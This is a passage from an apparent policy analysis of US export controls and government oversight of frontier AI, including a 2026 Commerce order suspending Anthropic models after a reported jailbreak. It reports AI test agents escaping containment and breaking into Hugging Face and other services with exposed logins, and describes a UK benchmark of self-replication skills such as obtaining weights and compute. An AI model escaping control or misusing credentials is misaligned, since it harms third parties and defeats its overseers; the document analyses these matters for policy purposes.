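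Some requirements specifically protected model weights. The company had to keep them on machines that served no other organization and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. Any connection fast enough to copy out the whole model within six months had to be narrow, carefully reviewed, and limited to specific requests. For a hypothetical model with one terabyte of weights, this rule would apply to any connection that let out more than about 63 kilobytes a second, a small fraction of what an ordinary home internet line can carry.

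The rule's condition on training concerned where the training took place and for whom. An approved company needed the Bureau's permission to train a controlled model outside the favored countries or for a customer from outside them. It could fine-tune such a model there without permission if this took no more than a quarter of the original training compute. Since 2009, the Bureau had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau therefore had to write these limits as conditions on chip buyers.

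None of the conditions required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, write a safety plan or halt training after a bad result. A Norwegian company could have bought 20,000 chips for a data center in Norway and trained a frontier model without any safety tests. It would first have had to certify that it would not pass the chips to prohibited users, or rent them to companies from outside the favored countries for training controlled models. The security standards would not have applied to that data center either. Companies from the closest allies faced the fewest conditions, though some of them were among the most likely to train a frontier model.

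The drafters did recognize the dangers of advanced models. The preamble in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It also says that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". The rule therefore relied on restricting models to trusted entities, and did not address the possibility that a trusted company might itself be reckless.

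The rule's treatment of published models shows the difference most clearly. The rule created an export classification for closed weights, including those that foreign companies had trained on American chips, but it let developers publish their weights freely. It also exempted a closed model if training it took less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so the control would have narrowed as open models improved. This approach makes sense for denial, since there is no point in withholding what China can already download. It makes much less sense for public safety, because a developer can't recall dangerous weights once they are public.

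### From a press release to formal removal

Nvidia, which stood to sell more chips without the rule, complained that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review". The Bureau did put the rule into effect before it received public comments, and delayed only the date for complying. Allies also objected. The favored list included ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. The European Commission said the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

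On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told staff not to enforce it. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as quoted in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Formally removing the rule took another 18 months. The Bureau sent the White House budget office a final rule on February 26, 2026, and had withdrawn it by March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its official agenda, the Bureau had described a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad.

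The old rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, called this a time of uncertainty for exporters. According to Pillsbury, Senator Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule. The Commerce Department argued that the announcement was only an early step toward rescission. GAO disagreed in May 2026, concluding that the department should have sent Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. Congress could then have voted to overturn that decision. GAO's conclusion did not bring the rule back into use.

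The Bureau finally removed most of it on November 19, 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that the Bureau kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The Bureau lost the classification for model weights, which was the closest thing it had to a standing export control on the models themselves.

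### Was the Bureau ever tested?

A defender of the Bureau could say that politicians ended both efforts before its staff could succeed or fail. The reporting proposal was just over four months old when Trump revoked the order behind it, and the Bureau never enforced the main requirements of the Diffusion Rule. Its staff never had to choose between reading a safety report and pursuing a smuggler, so neither episode supports Biber's prediction that they would neglect the report. If staff time were decisive, one would expect security requirements to outlast testing requirements, but both fell because a new president did not want them.

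This defense is convincing for the daily work but less so for the drafting, which officials had finished under a president who wanted safer AI. They justified their questions about safety at home mostly as a matter of defense readiness, and they set no standard there. The demanding standards they set abroad were for security and trustworthy ownership.

The law explains part of this. Officials had to fit the domestic questions to the Defense Production Act. They had more freedom abroad, where they could attach conditions to chip sales, and they used some of those conditions for purposes other than denying access to chips. An approved data center had to show that it respected human rights or had a credible plan to do so, and it could not let its chips support censorship or unlawful surveillance. A requirement to test whether models could help with biological weapons would have fit the rule's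 stated reasons at least as well. Perhaps officials left it out because there was no accepted test, or because allies would have resented it. But one would also expect this omission from an agency used to checking who the buyer is.

The legal form of these measures did little to protect them. The reporting proposal depended on a presidential order. The Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation under the Export Control Reform Act, but a press release was enough to stop its enforcement. The Act allowed the Bureau to impose such conditions but did not require it to keep them. The Bureau's supply-chain office, which had posts funded by Congress and a mission aimed at foreign adversaries, lasted longer.

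The greatest loss may have been experience, since Bullock expected the Bureau to learn from regular reports what to ask and how to interpret the answers, which it could hardly learn from a single survey. If the reporting rule had taken effect by April 2025, developers would have sent seven rounds of notices by the end of October 2026. By the seventh round, officials might have been asking much better questions, or they might not have been reading the answers. Outsiders would have had trouble telling which, because such answers are generally confidential under the Defense Production Act.

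## The June 2026 export order against two American AI models

The Trump administration dropped the reporting proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule before either had forced a developer to change a model. The next attempt to control a domestic developer came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, not to let any foreigner use its two newest models without a license. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone in the world. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

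### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

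Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico story, cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials.

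By the next morning the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and Bessent were discussing what to do. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. They described hours of talks with a company that would not listen, but an Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the company got 90 minutes and no details.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. He required a license to transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, and it had turned both models off by about 10 p.m.

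Anthropic's engineers and government officials met almost daily after that. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong."

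On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

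### The legal route

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice that the Bureau had sent Nvidia about the H20. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 744.22(b) of the Bureau's regulations, lets officials require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this second power.

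Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order treated users in Canada and China the same. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the Bureau's is-informed letters about chips have usually dealt with specific buyers.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, both of which they said Section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contains twelve questions, mostly about evidence and standards.

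Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because an is-informed letter does not need the approval of State, Defense and Energy. He is probably right about letters in general, but this does not clearly settle the question about section 4817. Without a review, the departments that vote on ordinary chip shipments had no formal vote on an order that affected hundreds of millions of users. In Allison's terms, Lutnick was alone in the action channel, although the Treasury and the White House had plenty of informal influence.

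### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on a server and only an answer goes to Canada. If the same person is in Chicago, nothing leaves the United States, and the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things that such an order might control. The table combines his analysis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) with the one in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

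| What officials control | Whom it affects | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly the company's foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get information needed to build something the regulations cover | Arguably, if a particular answer counts as "technology" |
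| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the Bureau has not treated similar cloud services as exports |

Lutnick's order was of the broadest kind. The Bureau had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, to the effect that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the Bureau lacked the power. (This is not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.)

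The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to the model resembles releasing it slowly. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code that people write. The Bureau also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

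Most of the lawyers who commented were skeptical. Charlie Bullock, who had studied the earlier reporting proposal, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground." Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that before Bloomberg published the letter.

No court ever decided the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

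Legion argued that the order went beyond what the statutes allow, and that the models were informational materials, which another law protects from some economic sanctions. The first argument was a sensible choice because the Export Control Reform Act shields most of the Bureau's decisions from ordinary claims that an agency acted unreasonably.

Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The encryption dispute ended similarly, when the government changed its rules before a full appeals court could rehear Daniel Bernstein's case. An agency that withdraws an order as soon as the affected company cooperates may never have to defend it in court. The department can therefore use the same legal theory again,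 though its legality is no more certain than it was in June.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

As of June 24, the government had not publicly explained its concern. Its account comes mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, an adviser to the president. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By this account, the order was a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem caused the order (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

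Security agencies were worried before Fable 5 came out. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given access to its earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organizations than officials had approved, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls. Semafor later reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but could not say what the suspicion was based on.

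Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It said that government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way through them, and that no developer can stop every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release one. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, including some of its own small ones, could do the same.

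Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order. This evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic, which gave Moussouris the report and is also the source of the published account of CAISI's opinion. But if the government had a worse example, it had more to gain than anyone from publishing it.

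The general worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself considered the unguarded model too dangerous to release widely. A small flaw in Fable's safeguards therefore mattered more than the same flaw in a weaker model would have. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). That is a reasonable case for delay, but it would have applied equally before June 9, when the government let the release go ahead.

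The way the order ended is also some evidence of the motive. Officials accepted a fix for one technique and promises of cooperation, which would have been far too little if they had thought the model was too dangerous for the public whatever its safeguards. They seem to have cared at least as much about whether the company would do what they asked as about the model's danger.

### Retaliation and Amazon's part

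Many people suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it tried to limit military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the same doubt and adds that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

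Sacks denied any connection, and some evidence supports him. The complaint came from outside the government, and officials asked for a voluntary fix before they sent an order. They also lifted the order within three weeks, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was unusually vulnerable. In late June they asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

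Officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI, but OpenAI had not yet released its models, and it agreed to wait. The order can therefore be explained without revenge. Their bad relationship with Anthropic probably made officials less patient, and they said as much to reporters when they complained about a lack of trust.

CEPA, a Washington policy institute, points out that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, which makes its role awkward. Amazon seems unlikely to have plotted to damage a rival, since it had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and sold Fable 5 through its own cloud service. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

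But the government acted about a day after his call, and it's unclear whether anyone independent had checked the report by then. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a system is already captured if one company's unchecked claim decides the outcome, whatever the company's motives. That seems right, and the next company to make such a claim may have less to lose than Amazon did.

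### What the order controlled

The order restricted who could use the models and set no requirements for how Anthropic built them. If the company had been able to check every user's nationality, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for American citizens and permanent residents, with the same safeguards that had alarmed the White House. A criminal in Ohio could have kept using it, while the British government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models for dangers at the time, would have lost access.

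The ban on Anthropic's own foreign staff was even odder because, as Rozenshtein notes, the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted the staff two weeks later.

Transformer argues that nationality was only a legal device, and that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone. The first demand on June 12 supports this, because officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it altogether, as a safety regulator would. They turned to export law when they did not get what they asked for.

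This is a fairly pure case of mission creep, since officials used export powers to recall a domestic product. A defender could say that officials mainly feared foreign hackers, so the aim was still denial. Each account probably fits some officials. The National Security Agency's concern about the Korean company was about denial, while Bessent's concern about attacks on banks would have been the same if the attackers were American.

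Even on the broadest reading, the order had little to do with reckless training. By June 12 Anthropic had finished training the model, and it remained free to train another. The official who complained of "recklessness" was referring to the company's response to a report about a released product. Anthropic's promises in June also concerned releases and misuse. A developer could have trained a more dangerous model and used it only internally without breaking any of them, unless the promise to report "security risks" covers more than it appears to.

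Export controls could still affect such a developer. The encryption controls could not reach a company with no foreign customers, but the June order shows that a deemed-export rule can deprive a company of its foreign engineers. Losing them would seriously harm most AI laboratories, and the threat might persuade managers to accept safety conditions. The pressure would be indirect, because the American engineers could legally continue the same training run, probably with fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

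The export order may mainly affect how companies behave when they are not under such an order. The president's June 2 executive order set up a voluntary review of new models. Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the review now know that the Bureau can restrict their products, according to S&P Global. Axios quoted a person familiar with the episode who called the result a "de-facto licensing regime." The National Security Agency influenced encryption products in a similarly informal way in the 1990s.

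The June order had no published standard. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, but nobody defined that level. The four members of Congress asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all in the same way, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A company can hardly design a safe product around a rule it cannot read. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that heard Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. When a Republican made a similar point, Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

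### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a month later, OpenAI had an accident that came much closer to the problem of a careless developer. AI agents it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), the models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. OpenAI's models did this harm without a malicious user, whereas the concern in June was that a user might do harm with Anthropic's model.

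Is-informed letters are private, so the Commerce Department may have sent OpenAI one even if none has been reported. But an order like the one in June would have been nearly useless here, because it would have barred foreigners from the models while letting OpenAI's American staff repeat the same test in the same faulty environment. Export law would have had a clearer role if an agent had copied a model's weights to a server abroad. It has no obvious rule for agents that break into another company's computers because their developer did not contain them.

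The government's early look at OpenAI's models may not have helped either. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as a model that escaped. OpenAI had shown the government what the GPT-5.6 models could do before it previewed them in June. It had also limited the preview to approved partners, but restricting who may use a model does not test whether the developer can contain it.

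Two members of Congress responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, had also signed the June letter asking Lutnick for his standards. He evidently did not object to the government having a shutdown power, but he did not look to export law for it.

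### How the theories did

The June order strongly supports the expectation that legal powers spread faster than expertise. About a day after Jassy's call, Lutnick used a power that his department had never used before, and applied it to a kind of product that the department had never controlled. The head of the Bureau then told Congress that judging the model was another office's job. The theory needs one correction, however, because the Commerce Department did have people who could test the safeguards, and their work informed the negotiations before Lutnick lifted the order. The department had no rule requiring them to test the safeguards before he signed it.

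The order also fits fairly well with Wilson's view of where new duties come from. The pressure came from the Treasury and the White House, which wanted action by the end of the day, and there is no sign that the Bureau's staff had been hoping to regulate AI models. The National Security Agency is a partial exception if it was pressing for controls before the release.

Allison's organizational-process model explains the form of the order. Officials were worried about hacking, but they wrote about foreign persons, licenses and diversion because those were the categories they had. When they relaxed the order on June 26, they used a list of approved recipients.

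The June order fits poorly with the simple version of bureaucratic politics, which predicts that the Commerce Department will side with American sellers. Lutnick stopped a leading American company from selling its best product, and did so in a day. Later in the year he reportedly held up action against Megaspeed for about six months. Bessent wanted action both times. Lutnick may have treated the cases differently because listing Megaspeed risked a trade war with China, while the June order mostly hurt a company that the administration already disliked.

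The order also shows that a powerful official can take up a safety goal. Bessent took charge because he feared that AI-powered attacks would threaten the financial system, which is the Treasury's responsibility. Officials may be slower to take up other dangers. For example, no cabinet secretary has an equally clear stake in whether a developer can contain its own agents during a test.

Biber's prediction that an agency will understaff a second duty remains untested. The order was an emergency that occupied a few senior people for 18 days, and nobody at the Bureau had to choose between it and a smuggling case. The letters are the only evidence so far for the prediction that orders from the top produce letters sooner than lasting changes in daily work. In July Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. He was also asking Congress for more enforcement money,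 but that request predated the order, so it is not evidence of how the Bureau reacted.

The evidence on Selznick's worry about co-optation is mixed. The order placed a large burden on a leading developer, which a captured agency would not normally do. But the most detailed proposal for a standard has since come from the industry. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The score is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and nobody in government had published better ones. But if officials adopt the scale, the companies they are supposed to check will have decided which jailbreaks count as serious.

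A scale of this kind, or a figure like Anthropic's 99 percent, would also give officials something to count. Anthropic's figure measures how often the new classifier stops the one technique in Amazon's report. A developer could do as well on every technique officials had heard about and still not know how well its model would resist a new one.

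## Defense and intelligence agencies as judges of domestic models

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, President Trump had set up a calmer way to examine new models. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, put the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) in charge and gave the Commerce Department a consulting role. The NSA has far more experts on hacking than the Bureau of Industry and Security, so it can judge much better what a powerful model can do. But its experts spend their careers on hostile states and criminals, so they would naturally ask first what such people could do with the model and have less reason to ask how carefully the developer trained it.

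### A benchmark for hacking

Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a review would run roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials test the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold.
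3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. Trump's order also states that the relevant section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

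The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but wrote poor attack code would not be covered. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models on published ones and foreign hackers could learn what American agencies look for. But secrecy also prevents developers from checking their own models against the threshold and outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

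The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on agencies' existing funds. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find some dangers. The Treasury, which is supposed to lead a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

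The order's focus on hacking makes more sense given the agencies in charge. Treasury Secretary Bessent worried about attacks on banks, the Department of Homeland Security defends civilian government networks, and the NSA breaks into foreign networks. An order led by health officials might well have started with pathogens. None of the three lead agencies has the job of checking whether a developer can control its own model.

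The timing of the review also limits what reviewers can find. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with outside partners, when most of the training is usually over. Developers may ask about a model earlier, but the timing is up to them.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through something like this process in late June, when officials asked the company to release the models first to a small group of partners. The agencies had until August 1 to design the benchmark and the framework for developers, so officials made this request more than a month before any threshold was due.

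The administration did not publish the framework that followed in August. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government still went ahead with the reviews, and by early October it had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. The Commerce Department was managing the reviews, although it had only a consulting role in June, probably because it already employed people to test models. Allison's organizational-process model would predict this.

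Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It is not formally one, because the order sets no penalty for a developer that skips the review. But the order's disclaimer of licensing covers only its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. These include the export power that Lutnick used against Anthropic, and Kessler has openly linked that power to the review.

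A company could still refuse, release its model and take the government to court, where the legal theory behind the June order looked weak. Few companies would want to risk their main product that way, so Conner's description seems closer to the truth than the order's wording. This license is unusual, though, because applicants ordinarily know what they have to show, how long the agency may take and how to appeal. Anthropic had no such guidance when it released its models in June.

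A review's ability to detect reckless training depends more on what it tests than on whether it is compulsory. If the government made the review compulsory but still tested only for hacking, it would learn no more about a developer's internal safeguards than it does now.

### The testing center and its three names

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has had three names in three years. Its duties have also changed, though not with every new name.

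| Name | From | What entered its remit | What left |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Dangers to national security, public safety and individual rights, including models that act autonomously | – |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | Weaknesses and hidden malicious behavior in foreign models, and resistance to foreign regulation of American companies | Individual rights, and any explicit mention of autonomy |
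| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Fall 2026 | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing |

The center came closest to covering loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, near the end of the Biden administration. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed it to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. A president can evidently choose to include loss of control in a security memorandum.

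When Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also gave it work plainly aimed at a foreign adversary. That September the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them much easier than American models to trick into following malicious instructions.

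Lutnick's list did not include autonomy, but he did not forbid work on it. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center a part in a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems. Loss of control was therefore no longer an explicit part of the center's testing, but it remained a research topic. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

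The latest name comes from September 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

A lack of money and staff may limit the center more than its formal remit does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, puts the center's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain gives its counterpart. For 2027, the Bureau has requested 45 times as much as the center receives. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. By August the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress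 were asking why.

The silence makes the center hard to judge. Its staff may be privately testing for loss of control, but outsiders could not tell whether they do it well. As at FEMA, the staff departures may do more lasting damage than any change to the center's mission.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press story also cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a similar plan in October, based on reporting by The Information. Three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

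A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to a new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

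Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Others think the center could gain influence and perhaps money. FEMA's history gives some support to the second view, since the agency did worse after its director lost direct access to the president. A tester closer to the decision-makers might also have had a say in the June order before Lutnick signed it.

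But access is useful only if officials don't suppress unwelcome findings. The Atomic Energy Commission's specialists on emergency cooling could at least testify at a public hearing. CAISI's staff have no comparable outlet, because their reporting line is informal and they publish no reports. Their superiors could also set a finding aside without leaving much of a record, because an informal arrangement has no written procedure to violate.

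### Britain's institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute would study dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The change in Washington four months later sounded much the same.

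The institute nevertheless kept working on loss of control. In April 2025 its researchers published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help, such as obtaining its weights, getting money and computing power, and keeping the copy running. Models at the time could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple defenses, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. In July the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend.

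So using the word "security" does not by itself displace research on loss of control. The British case is weaker evidence about security agencies, because the institute belongs to the ministry for science and technology and has hired researchers to study this kind of danger. It is closer to the separate agency that Holmstrom and Milgrom's results support for duties that are hard to measure. Ministers have also been willing to fund the work.

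The British work makes one of Conner's questions more important. The institute was testing Anthropic's models when the June order cut off foreign access. If the American framework stops developers from sharing new models with foreign governments, it could exclude one of the few public bodies that openly test for loss of control. Officials who think first about foreign access would naturally arrive at that result, even though it would be a strange one for a review of dangerous models.

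### The Pentagon's idea of a risky developer

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Congress created this label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems or spy on them, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose.

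The department had a serious argument. Commanders need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a system during an operation, and many people would rather have elected governments than companies decide what the military may do. These concerns could justify buying from another supplier, but it is harder to see how they justify a label meant for hostile sabotage.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public statements. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case, which left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court had to decide whether Anthropic trained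 its models safely.

Anthropic limited the use of its models in weapons partly because it considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. This is a safety argument, whether or not it is correct, but the Pentagon treated the resulting limit as the risk. A developer with poor internal safeguards that accepted every military use would have given the Pentagon no reason to apply the label. This fits Halperin's account of organizations well, since a military department judges suppliers by what they contribute to its operations.

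### An intelligence chief takes over AI policy

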